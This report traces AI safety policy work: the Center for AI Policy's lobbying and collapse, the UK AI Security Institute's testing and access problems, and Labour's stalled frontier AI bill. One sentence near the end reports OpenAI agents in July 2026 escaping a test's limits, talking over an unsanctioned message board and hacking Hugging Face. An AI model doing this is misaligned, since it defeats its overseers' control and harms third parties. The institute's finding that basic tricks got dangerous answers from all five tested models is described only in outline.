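The bill's main provision would have required every developer of a frontier model to get a private audit. Some developers already hired outside evaluators, but because no law required this, the evaluators had little bargaining power. Companies often gave them too little time and a preview version that lacked some of the finished model's abilities. A small new government office, with special powers to recruit technical staff, would have checked that the audits were accurate and complete, and could have blocked a model's release if they were not.

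The bill also covered liability for disasters. If a developer, the maker of an add-on and a user had all contributed to a catastrophe, a court could have held any of them responsible for all of the damage. This would have kept a rich developer from escaping liability by passing the risky work to a partner with no money. The federal government could have sued on the public's behalf, but private groups could have sued only if they had suffered at least $1 billion in tangible damage. Green-Lowe wanted liability as well as regulation because, he argued, officials will never know as much about a model as the company that built it, so the company needs its own financial reason to be careful.

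Other clauses would have required the largest data centres to meet security standards and verify who their customers were, and wholesalers to report selling 100 or more specialised AI chips in a quarter. Officials would also have had emergency powers to act against a system that was causing a catastrophe or escaping human control.

CAIP did not ask for a pause. Green-Lowe thought that a worldwide moratorium would probably protect people better than audits if governments could enforce it, but congressional staff responded to the idea with "blank stares" and soon ended the meeting. When he proposed audits, they invited him back. The hardware clauses would still have made a later pause easier, because the government had no list of the country's data centres and would have needed months to find out who owned the chips. Trevor Levin's ratchet argument applies here too, and more strongly than it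 did to Biden's executive order, because Congress seldom repeals its own laws.

Green-Lowe's approach also partly answers Nate Soares' complaint that modest bills make the danger look modest. CAIP described the danger in full, then asked for less than the description seemed to call for. A listener who accepts that AI might end humanity may wonder why the remedy is a private audit, especially since auditors tend to depend on the companies they audit for their next contract. The plan would have depended heavily on the government office. The 2025 version, which CAIP rewrote to appeal to Republicans, relied even more on private auditors and less on officials.

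CAIP also supported easier bills, such as funding for NIST and a public computing centre for academics. But it left most of that work to ARI and others, because Green-Lowe expected such bills to pass whenever Congress returned to the subject. He was too optimistic, at least about NIST's testing centre, which Congress had still not passed a law authorizing by December 2026.

### What 406 meetings produced

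Four volunteers with no political experience started CAIP in June 2023. Most of the original team left soon after the first professionals arrived that winter. Green-Lowe, originally the legislative director, ended up running the organisation, writing its bill and raising its money. He did not have a full team of ten until January 2025. By then, his two lobbyists knew Congress well. Brian Waldrip had been legislative director to a Republican congressman from Florida, and Kate Forscey had advised Anna Eshoo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley.

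By May 2025, CAIP had held 406 meetings with congressional offices and hosted 20 events. Some events were panels on AI and music or AI and education, which attracted staff who might not have attended an event about extinction. At another event, held on Capitol Hill in February 2025, teams from 14 universities demonstrated dangerous uses of AI. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, toured the exhibits for half an hour. One aide said "that's terrifying" about a demonstration, according to a supporter who had worked with the group.

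Green-Lowe wrote that CAIP met most of the people responsible for AI policy in Congress about once a quarter. He presumably meant a small group of important offices, because his own total comes to between 50 and 60 meetings a quarter, and Congress has 535 members and about 250 committees and subcommittees. That was still a lot of access for two lobbyists. He was startled by how many aides had never heard that AI could pose a catastrophic risk. The Senate's closed forums had discussed that risk more than a year earlier, but they seem to have educated few people beyond those in the room.

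The strongest result he reports is that three offices accepted CAIP's edits to their draft bills. His examples include giving a safety office more power, keeping its officials financially independent, and assigning new powers to an agency able to use them. He would not name the offices because it would breach Washington etiquette, but he described their members as fairly senior and influential on AI. None of the bills passed, so outsiders can't compare the drafts. An office also gives up little by accepting a change to a bill that is unlikely to pass.

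Endorsements are better documented. CAIP publicly backed about a dozen bills, and three sponsors quoted it in their press releases. It was the only group listed as endorsing the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have provided $5 million to work out how sellers of synthetic DNA should check their customers. Green-Lowe found it "pretty insane" that nobody else had stepped forward. His surprise was reasonable, since people in the field had been recommending DNA screening for years and an endorsement takes almost no effort. He argued, plausibly, that when a bill has no public supporters, legislators conclude that experts don't much care about the problem.

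CAIP also endorsed two candidates for Congress. One of them, the New Jersey Republican Tom Kean Jr., later wrote to the heads of AI companies to ask whether they were keeping their voluntary promises on security. Green-Lowe says the letter echoed wording from CAIP's questionnaire for candidates. This is the easiest of his claims of influence to check, because anyone with both texts can compare them, but the letter did not require the companies to do anything. Several offices had also invited CAIP to suggest additions to the annual defence and spending bills. It submitted fifteen and ran out of money while still following up on them.

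Legis1, which tracks lobbying, puts CAIP's disclosed spending from December 2023 to early 2025 at $483,720, or about $1,200 per meeting. Green-Lowe put the cost of the whole organisation at about $2 million, or closer to $5,000 per meeting. Neither figure shows how much influence the money bought. A former member of CAIP's policy staff later wrote that "we don't really know" whether the work had made a difference.

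Green-Lowe would have said that this was the wrong moment to judge. Congress often acts after a shock, as it did with the Patriot Act after the September 11 attacks of 2001 and the Dodd-Frank Act after the 2008 financial crisis. He thought that safety groups had wasted such an opportunity in the spring of 2023 because they had neither a bill nor lobbyists. CAIP's job was to have both ready for the next one. The group had been closed for about ten months when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed Washington in April 2026. One of the bills before Congress at the end of that year would require independent audits of frontier systems, but there is no evidence that it used CAIP's text.

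### The count of researchers and advocates

In the spring of 2025, while CAIP was running out of money, Green-Lowe tried to measure how the field divided its effort. He counted 202.5 full-time researchers working on AI governance in the United States and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers for every advocate.

He took the names from organisations' websites and LinkedIn, and sorted people mostly by job title. A "policy analyst" or "fellow" counted as a researcher, and a "communications director" or "government relations associate" as an advocate. He divided managers and support staff by the work they supported. He left out government employees, most professors, people working on technical safety, and anyone opposed to all coordination on AI. He also excluded CAIP's ten staff, because he expected them to be looking for jobs. Counting all ten as advocates would lower the ratio to 3.1.

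The count is hard to check because Green-Lowe chose not to publish the list, though he offered to show it to people he trusted who had a specific question. He admitted to making a "snap judgment" about whether each person worked on AI governance. He also left out researchers at British organisations whose research is useful in Washington, including 32 at the Centre for the Governance of AI, so the true imbalance may be larger than he found. The former CAIP staff member thought a ratio of five to one was more realistic.

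Job titles are a bigger problem, because many researchers also brief officials. Green-Lowe allowed for this by assuming that every researcher spends a tenth of their time on advocacy and is half as effective at it as a professional. That gives about 180 researchers to 65 advocates, still nearly three to one. But if researchers spent a quarter of their time on advocacy and were as effective as professionals, the ratio would fall to about 1.4 to one. RAND's Jeff Alstott, a researcher by title, supplied draft text for Biden's executive order and probably influenced federal policy more than any registered safety lobbyist did in those years.

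Green-Lowe argued that the field needed more advocates than researchers, and compared research to surveying a building site. A full-time surveyor is worth having on a site with a thousand builders, because a better layout helps all of them, but if only two people are on the site, both should be putting up walls. In his scheme, legislators and regulators change companies' incentives directly, advocates persuade the legislators, and drafters write the bills that the advocates promote. Most papers on AI governance only comment on policies that nobody has drafted, or set out general considerations, so a long chain of other people must act before the papers can affect anything. He wanted perhaps 10 or 20 percent of the field to work on drafting and most of the rest to talk to politicians.

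The analogy captures the danger of writing papers that no official reads, but it understates what research can do for an advocate. Green-Lowe cited debates over the right computing threshold as an example of work that is too remote, yet California law uses the threshold from Biden's order, which is no longer in force. Research jobs also train people whom governments later hire, such as Paul Christiano, who joined the US AI Safety Institute. Neither point shows that the field needed 200 researchers, and Green-Lowe never said that research was unnecessary.

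The former staff member separately estimated that less than 3 percent of AI safety funding went to advocacy. Published grants suggested less than 2 percent. Somebody familiar with the funding put the likely range at 1 to 10 percent, with a best guess of 2.5 percent, or about $20 million out of perhaps $800 million a year. These numbers are rough because funders don't publish every grant, and some have said they might keep political grants private. The estimate also covers only direct lobbying of the kind 501(c)(4) groups do, and compares it with all spending on AI safety, including technical research. It therefore can't confirm the three-to-one ratio, which concerns governance work alone, but it does support the broader claim that lobbying was a very small part of the field's spending.

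### Why the money ran out

In 2024 several donors gave CAIP six-figure sums after a single half-hour video call, and Green-Lowe's main difficulty was finding people to hire. In 2025 CAIP's income fell by more than half. That May it had about $150,000 in the bank and costs of $133,000 a month, nearly all for salaries and health insurance. Green-Lowe appealed to readers of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, and at least one of them gave $10,000. By June CAIP had stopped operating.

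Green-Lowe listed eight funders he had approached without success, including Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and MIRI. At least one entry is doubtful. The list included Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, but someone there replied that it had not spoken with CAIP before and was happy to forward donations to CAIP. Green-Lowe later published several of the rejections.

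Open Philanthropy's email was the most informative. The funder praised CAIP's thinking on policy but doubted its "political aptitudes". It found CAIP's lobbying record better than it had first thought, but still not good enough to clear an "especially high bar" for 501(c)(4) groups. It set the bar high because such grants are more sensitive and because their worse tax treatment makes donors scarce. Longview wrote that CAIP was doing good work but that other opportunities were more promising. An adviser to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had supported CAIP before, admitted to "mainly deferring to what DC people told me". A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund had the opposite worry from most of CAIP's critics. He thought CAIP was blurring the difference between unreliable AI and AI that kills everyone, and might be giving up honesty for influence. Green-Lowe replied with three recent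 articles in which CAIP had been quite explicit about extinction.

CAIP caused some of its own trouble. Its former staff member mainly blamed fast hiring, which had put people in jobs that didn't suit them and left gaps in technical knowledge. Staff also disagreed about the group's direction, and two members of the founding team left early, including co-founder Thomas Larsen, who was well known in the field and left in the spring of 2024. Green-Lowe said Larsen had found political change harder than expected and doubted CAIP could succeed in the time available. Green-Lowe thought funders had read far too much into Larsen's departure. The former staff member had at first mostly blamed the funders, but gave more weight to CAIP's mistakes after talking to people who knew the funders.

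Green-Lowe blamed how funders make decisions. He had spent five years running grant competitions for homelessness services, which scored every application against published criteria, and he was appalled to find nothing similar in AI safety. By his count, the field's grantmaking teams employed four academic types for every political advocate, and none of their members had made grants at a mainstream foundation. He suspected that they funded research because it was familiar. One grantmaker defended the lack of targets by saying that groups would game them, for instance by arranging hundreds of low-quality meetings. That is a fair response to anyone who emphasizes the 406 figure, but it doesn't explain why the rejections were so vague.

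Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants, wrote in a forum post, *lukeprog's quick takes*, that the funder prioritized training people and producing basic knowledge "rather than work that advocates for specific interventions". He suggested that this was because people still disagreed too much about which dangers matter most, how soon they might arrive and what would reduce them. A bad law can also do more harm than a bad paper, which mostly wastes its author's time, because the law can last for decades. This position is reasonable for anyone who thinks there is time to find out more, but it fits badly with a belief that the most dangerous systems may be only a few years away.

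One forum reader suggested that hostile press coverage of the field's funders had made political grants too risky. Others noted that major donors had investments in AI companies, or close ties to people who did, and might be reluctant to fund anything that slowed those companies down. Tallinn doesn't fit that theory well, because he was an early investor in Anthropic but funded CAIP anyway. Another reader warned against giving to a group that every large funder had turned down, since funders often hear criticism that they can't repeat in public.

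Open Philanthropy's grant to ARI is the best evidence here. At $1.5 million a year, it was almost as large as CAIP's $1.6 million budget. So Open Philanthropy was willing to fund a 501(c)(4) that lobbied Congress on AI, and it chose one led by a former congressman, with a broader, calmer message. Funders' general preference for research explains why there was so little money for lobbyists, but CAIP's weaknesses probably better explain why Open Philanthropy gave it nothing. CAIP's bluntness may also have counted against it, though no funder gave that as a reason in the rejections Green-Lowe published.

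### The groups still lobbying in 2026

CAIP's website and legal entity remained after its staff had gone. Before he left, the former staff member gathered its internal documents for anyone who wanted to start a successor. In the autumn of 2025, he knew of no other advocacy group developing a comprehensive bill on catastrophic risk.

ARI did much better than CAIP. By the time CAIP closed, ARI had the largest team of any group lobbying on the issue, and a July 2026 filing in U.S. Senate records shows it was still active. That month, in the separate field of election spending, Public First Action announced a $15 million campaign to win Republicans over to AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*), a sum that would have funded CAIP for nine years.

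The smaller groups had less secure funding. *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors*, a forum discussion prompted by CAIP's closure, lists the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, PauseAI's American branch and the AI Policy Network as seeking money. The AI Policy Network has lobbied Congress since early 2024 under Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official who speaks openly about losing control of superintelligence, so frank lobbying like CAIP's continued in Washington after it closed. One participant believed the network had since raised enough to cover most of 2026. The same person thought donations to politicians and political action committees did about five times as much good as donations to even the best lobbying groups.

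The argument over research and advocacy also continued in the comments on *Stop donating to AI safety research*. One reader objected that the author had missed several policy grants of more than $1 million Open Philanthropy had made in 2025. The author replied that the recipients all seemed to be 501(c)(3)s, not lobbying groups. Another reader, in Britain, wanted to work on AI safety and had five or six years of lobbying experience and good contacts in the relevant government departments. They had seen one or two jobs in six months to a year of looking.

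## The UK AI Safety Institute

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) spent two years asking Congress for a small office that could check frontier models. Britain had already set up a similar body by the end of 2023, after about seven months' work, with far more money and no new law. The UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) has never had the power to block a release, which CAIP wanted for its office. It is still probably the biggest government initiative that people from the safety field helped bring about in these years.

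### How a growth project became a safety project

In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's government argued in a white paper that it was too early to regulate large general-purpose models. Soon afterwards it announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, modelled on the team that had bought Britain's Covid vaccines. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes the taskforce as meant largely to give Britain its own AI capabilities and to get businesses and public services using them, with safety as one aim among several.

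The taskforce's purpose changed within weeks. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met Sunak, discussed the risk of extinction, and suggested that Britain could lead an international summit. In June Sunak announced the summit and put Ian Hogarth in charge of the taskforce. Hogarth, an entrepreneur and AI start-up investor, had signed the pause letter and had written that spring that "we are not powerless to slow down this race". He said the department had one full-time researcher on frontier AI when he arrived.

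Matt Clifford, co-founder of the start-up investor Entrepreneur First, helped prepare the summit as one of Sunak's two representatives and became vice-chair of the taskforce's advisory board. Yoshua Bengio, Paul Christiano and the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, also joined the board.

Nobody outside Downing Street can say who persuaded Sunak. The company heads met him, and he had his own reasons to listen: close ties to Silicon Valley and a desire for Britain to have a global role. But the change in the taskforce is easier to trace than most of the influence claimed for the Washington groups. Its purpose changed after Hogarth arrived, while its £100 million budget stayed the same.

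*U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) reported that Sunak was pressing other governments to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm", and the Bletchley declaration did include the word "catastrophic". In a speech just before the summit, he said that companies should not be "marking their own homework", but also that Britain would not "rush to regulate". The AI Safety Institute was consistent with both positions because it tests models without regulating them.

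He launched the institute on 2 November 2023, at the end of the summit. According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the institute would make sure that Britain and the world were not "caught off guard" by progress in AI. The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that, under limits set by the government, the institute would not declare any system safe or be responsible for decisions about releases.

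### The advisers' links to funders and companies

In September 2023 Politico reported on the influence of "Silicon Valley doomers" over the prime minister's plans. The next month The Citizens, a nonprofit that investigates technology and democracy, set out his advisers' interests in a dossier and in Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023).

Some of the links were to Open Philanthropy and the effective altruism movement. David Krueger, one of two "expert researchers" on the taskforce, had received about $2.3 million from organisations connected to the movement, presumably in research grants. When Open Philanthropy made its $30 million grant to OpenAI, Christiano worked for OpenAI, was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, and shared a house with its executive director. Other links were to companies. The investors in Clifford's firm included two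 co-founders of DeepMind, whose models were among those the taskforce expected to examine. One of the two, Demis Hassabis, still ran DeepMind.

The most awkward case was the Alignment Research Center, one of the taskforce's technical partners. Christiano ran it while sitting on the taskforce's advisory board. The government may have had little choice, but giving work to an adviser's own organisation is a conflict of interest.

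The government said little in reply. The taskforce promised in its first progress report that all appointments would follow the department's normal policy on conflicts of interest, and Hogarth was responsible for declaring and managing his own. The department did not respond when The Citizens asked what this meant in practice or whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI.

The investigation documented the links well but did not identify a decision that they had changed. It also described effective altruism, somewhat inaccurately, as centred on "earning to give", which is only one of the movement's ideas. Like Horizon's critics, The Citizens complained about the neglect of present harms, and the taskforce did neglect them. But Sunak had picked Hogarth because of his published views on frontier AI, so hidden influence isn't needed to explain this neglect.

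### Staff, tests and tools in 2024

The institute paid less than the AI companies but still hired well from them. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, became its research director. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, came from OpenAI and had earlier led research at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank that Open Philanthropy funds. She later also became the prime minister's adviser on AI, a more senior position than any fellow or lobbyist in Washington is known to have reached.

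Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said he would have expected a government testing body to go "extraordinarily wrong", but that the institute moved as fast as a start-up and began large-scale tests as soon as it had a model. Ritchie and colleagues quote him approvingly, though they wrote from Leung's old think tank and were hardly neutral.

In May 2024 the institute published results for five well-known models, which it did not name:

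- In chemistry and biology, it put more than 600 expert-written questions to the models, and several did about as well as people with doctoral training.
- In cybersecurity, several models solved simple challenges meant for secondary school pupils but struggled with university-level ones.
- As agents, two models could finish short tasks, such as simple software problems, but none could plan and carry out longer ones.
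- All five gave dangerous answers when testers used basic tricks to get round their safety training.

The last finding was the most useful for policy, because every company had said its model would refuse such requests. The institute made it less useful by withholding the names, since a customer or a minister could not tell which company had the most to fix. The institute needed the companies to stay willing to share their next models, which may well be why it left the names out.

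That month it also released its testing software, Inspect, free for anyone to use. An evaluator gives Inspect a set of tasks, decides what tools the model may use, such as a web browser or a command line, and chooses how to grade the answers. Inspect runs the model through the tasks and records every step, which makes it much easier for one team to repeat another's test. By late 2026 several other national institutes and many independent evaluators used it, according to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). Inspect may last longer than anything else the institute made in 2024, because nobody needs a company's permission to use it.

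In April 2024 the British and American governments signed an agreement to develop common tests, carry out at least one joint exercise and exchange staff. The agreement led to the two joint tests that autumn. The institute also announced an office in San Francisco, close to the companies whose models it wanted to see.

### The Seoul commitments

The second AI summit took place in Seoul in May 2024, with Britain as co-host. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company agreed to do three things:

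1. define thresholds at which the severe risks from a model would be intolerable unless the company reduced them;
2. publish a framework, by the next summit in February 2025, explaining how it would keep its models below those thresholds;
3. not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not do so.

Taken literally, the third promise, made fourteen months after the pause letter, committed the companies to pause under certain conditions. But each company chose its own thresholds and judged whether it had crossed them, and nobody could penalise a company that broke the promise.

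The idea came from the safety field. In September 2023 Christiano's evaluation team proposed that companies decide in advance which dangerous abilities would make them stop, and Anthropic published the first such policy that month. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own. In the Seoul text, sixteen companies promised to follow such policies, and British officials did much of the work of getting them to sign. The institute itself played a smaller part, providing the secretariat for the scientific report that Bengio presented at the summit. The report gave governments a common account of the risks.

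Most of the signatories published frameworks, but keeping to them was harder. *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025) reports that by September 2025 civil society groups worried that Google DeepMind was failing to meet its commitments because of the way it released new models. It had released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" version in March and published the safety details weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a protest letter organised by PauseAI, so a public campaign was trying to enforce a promise won through work inside government.

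The third promise has fared worst. In July 2026 a panel of reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at danger thresholds. The panel called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The Future of Life Institute wants far stricter rules and chose the reviewers, but anyone can check the finding by comparing the companies' old and new policies.

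### What the companies promised, and when they let testers in

Testing models before release was supposed to be the institute's main work. In June 2023 Sunak told London Tech Week that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI would give British researchers early access to their models. At Bletchley he announced a "landmark agreement" between governments and companies to test new models before release. UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023) noted that it was unclear whether the agreement was voluntary or binding. It was voluntary, and nobody ever published a text setting out what each company had agreed to do.

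Early the next year, the Financial Times reported that companies were asking how long the tests would take and what would happen if the institute found a problem. A critic quoted by PoliticsHome warned that the government was "reliant on the goodwill of AI companies". In April 2024 Politico reported that Anthropic had released Claude 3, then among the most capable models, without letting the institute test it first. OpenAI and Meta were about to release models and had not given access either, according to four people close to the matter. Only Google DeepMind, based in London, had given the institute early access.

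Clark told Politico that testing before release was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Such testing is difficult because a company often finishes a model only days before selling it, and an earlier version may behave differently. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs and a former British deputy prime minister, objected to "jumping through hoops" in every country and said that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

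Politico's report may have been too harsh. One participant in an online discussion had heard privately from people at the institute and at one of the companies that the story was "very wrong" and that other developers were also sharing models early. This is hearsay, and the institute did not publish a list of the models it had seen. Nobody can find the wording of the companies' promise, so it is also difficult to prove that any of them broke it. Even so, no company is known to have contradicted Politico by naming a model it had shared.

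Access improved soon afterwards. The cases on record since then are mixed:

| Model | Release | Did the institute get it before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 (Anthropic) | March 2024 | No, according to Politico |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | June 2024 | Yes, and it shared its results with the American institute |
| o1 (OpenAI) | December 2024 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | March 2025 | No, only afterwards, Google told *TIME* |
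| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | September 2026 | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic), GPT-6 Sol and Luna (OpenAI) | September 2026 | Reportedly not |

Companies had some reasons to cooperate. The institute tested their models for free and could draw on government experts in weapons and cyberattacks whom a private evaluator could not hire. A company that refused risked bad publicity and, while ministers were discussing legislation, a stricter law. These incentives are weak when a company is in a hurry. Google DeepMind, the most cooperative developer in 2024, was late in giving the institute a major model to test a year later, and the worst consequence was an angry letter.

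The last two rows of the table have a different cause. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until American agencies had tested them. An American official explained that "they're American companies". Anthropic had already restricted Mythos 5.1 to organisations in the United States. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that on 22 September both companies released new models that the testers had apparently not seen.

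The White House changed its mind after 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relayed a report that developers could again share models with Britain without upsetting the administration. Still, a foreign government's request with no legal force had been enough to interrupt the institute's main work. A British law might not have helped much, since a company facing conflicting demands from the two governments would probably still have done what the US wanted.

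### Why Labour kept it and changed its name

Labour won the general election of July 2024, eight months after the institute opened, and seems never to have considered closing it. Labour thought the Conservatives had done too little about AI, so it was unlikely to abolish the institute, which was the one thing they had done. After Bletchley, Labour's technology spokesman, Peter Kyle, had mocked Sunak as an "inaction man" who warned of grave dangers and then declined to regulate.

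The American institute also survived an election, but only after the new administration found other uses for an office associated with Biden's executive order. In Britain, neither large party had campaigned against the institute, and most of its staff were civil servants, who stay when ministers leave. Even the political advisers stayed involved. Clifford wrote Labour's plan for AI, and Henry de Zoete, who had advised Sunak on AI, was running the institute in 2026 under Andy Burnham, the third prime minister it had served under. This continuity is good evidence for keeping AI out of party politics, although Britain's parties were already not far apart on AI.

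Kyle, by then technology secretary, announced in Munich on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected the institute's focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, which he left to other parts of his department, and it would gain a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office.

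People worried mainly about catastrophic risk lost little from this change. In 2023 Infosecurity Magazine had described a remit ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI. Kyle cut the first part and kept the second, writing that the country could not ignore dangers that come "from the models themselves". That July the institute started a £15 million fund for alignment research. The groups that lost out had always thought the institute too interested in extinction. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* objected to the UK institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's scientists and warned that using frontier models in defence creates security risks.

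Kyle may also have dropped the word "safety" to help attract American investment. Three days before his announcement, Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future, and Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's declaration. Kyle did not give investment as a reason, so this motive is inferred from the timing.

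### Whether it was still fit for purpose in late 2026

The institute had roughly eight times the budget of its American counterpart. In October 2026, HM Treasury promised another £120 million, more than the total Hogarth had started with (*Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The same package included a biosecurity laboratory that would use up to £200 million in credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, which may make it harder for the government to be firm with either company.

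The institute had more than 100 technical staff by 2025. In September 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung, the best known of them, would give up both her full-time posts for personal reasons and stay on as a part-time adviser.

*Science* published the AI Security Institute's research on how AI models persuade people. The institute also found that the best downloadable models now trailed the leading closed ones by four to seven months in hacking ability, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. This is a problem for anyone relying on early access, because a dangerous capability that testers find in a closed model may be available in a free download within half a year.

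In October, Taylor's *The UK's AI Security Institute* (2026) asked whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew. Cavanaugh and Camilleri thought it had been "highly effective", crediting it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, but argued that it could no longer count on seeing models first. They wanted it to set standards for private testing firms and lead research on harder problems, such as how to trace what AI agents do. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made a more basic criticism in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). It praised the institute's "invaluable work" but recommended legal powers to back it up, because voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access, or action when officials and a company disagree about a risk.

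On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Burnham told senior MPs that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, and that he wanted an agreement among the G20 countries in 2027. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) also reported the institute's warning that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems.

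## Labour's postponed frontier AI bill

Before winning the 2024 election, Labour promised to give legal backing to the UK AI Safety Institute, which can test a model only if the developer agrees. By December 2026, Britain had had two Labour prime ministers since the election, and neither had introduced a bill to do so. AI bills in Washington usually fail for lack of votes, but Labour had won a Commons majority of more than 150.

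### What Labour promised

In February 2024 Peter Kyle, then Labour's technology spokesman, told the BBC that a Labour government would replace AI companies' voluntary promises with a statutory code. Developers of very capable models would have to tell the government what they were building and share their test results. Labour's manifesto that June reduced this to "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The narrow wording also reassured other businesses that used AI. Nobody has shown who got the phrase into the manifesto. Safety groups wanted a commitment like this, but it also helped Labour look more serious about AI than Rishi Sunak.

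At the start of each session of Parliament, the monarch reads out the laws that the government plans to pass. The King's Speech of 17 July 2024 covered the frontier AI promise in one sentence, which said the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for those developing the most powerful models. The government published notes on about 40 bills that day, none of which was a frontier AI bill.

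According to press reports, ministers had in mind a short bill that would require companies to give the institute their large models for testing. Kyle also wanted to make the institute more independent of ministers. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, published while officials were drafting the legislation, describes a bill that would both address risks to public safety and support innovation and growth.

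Ministers never published a draft, so outsiders don't know which models the bill would have covered, how long the institute would have had to test them, or what would have happened if it found something alarming. A duty to submit models for testing would not by itself have given anyone the power to block their release. Still, the bill was the kind of small measure that Trevor Levin's ratchet argument supports, and an act of Parliament would have been much harder to cancel than President Biden's executive order.

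### How the bill kept slipping

Ministers had planned to consult the public and then publish the bill before Christmas 2024, but they did neither. In November Kyle, by then technology secretary, told a Financial Times conference that the voluntary agreements were working well and that legislation would follow in 2025. The government's official explanation for the delay was that it was still refining its proposals.

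In February 2025 the Guardian reported, citing anonymous Labour sources, that the bill would not appear before the summer. The sources said ministers wanted to align with Donald Trump's new administration and worried about making Britain less attractive to AI companies. Publicly, the government said only that it was still committed to legislation and would consult in due course. The claim about Trump rests on those anonymous sources, but the timing supports it, since Britain had just joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris summit's declaration.

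That June Kyle replaced the short bill with a plan for a "comprehensive" one, which would cover copyright as well as safety and would not be introduced until the next session of Parliament, a delay of about a year. The government had proposed letting AI companies train on copyrighted work unless its owners opted out, and musicians, writers and newspapers had publicly fought the idea. Peers led by the film director Beeban Kidron repeatedly amended a data bill to make AI companies disclose what they had trained on, but the Commons kept removing the amendments. Ministers eventually got the data bill through by promising to report on copyright and return to it later.

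The next session opened in May 2026 with a King's Speech that contained no frontier AI bill. Ministers had been losing interest in a single law. A government witness told a committee, in evidence published by UK Parliament, that "static forms of regulation" might not suit where the technology was going. The government preferred to build its own expertise and then regulate quickly where things went wrong. Others saw the internet as a warning against waiting. In a December 2025 debate reproduced in Westminster Brief's *AI safety*, a speaker who had worked for Ofcom, the communications regulator, recalled that Britain had held back from regulating the internet in order to support innovation, and had ended up with a few huge companies and less diversity and safety than people had wanted.

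The government also failed to settle the copyright dispute to which it had tied the safety bill. In a Lords debate on 4 June 2026, a peer complained that it was still putting off the issue (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

Keir Starmer's government ended that summer, and work on the bill ended too. Ministers had never introduced the bill, so Parliament had no text for the next government to take up.

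### Andy Burnham's first months

Burnham abolished the technology department, which had been responsible for the bill. *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (Saran, 2026) reported that in July 2026 peers used an urgent question to ask how the decision would affect funding and strategy for AI and science. The new AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, worked across the Cabinet Office and an enlarged business department. He attended cabinet, so AI was arguably better represented than before, even though it no longer had a department.

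That July, several OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test, communicated through an unsanctioned message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. The House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) reproduces a letter in which Chi Onwurah, the Labour chair of the Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough after this. She also objected that Matt Clifford, who had written Labour's AI plan, had taken a global lobbying role with Anthropic while remaining chair of a public research agency. The government had relied heavily on Clifford for advice, and he was now going to lobby for one of the few companies that the bill would have covered, though there is no evidence that he had slowed it.

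Other parliamentarians were asking for more than the original bill. On 3 September, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* that peers had called for a "kill switch" on such systems used in Britain. Eleven days later, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the MPs and peers on the Joint Committee on Human Rights demanded immediate action on discrimination, privacy and redress. They thought the law let large developers pass too much liability to the businesses and public bodies that use their systems.

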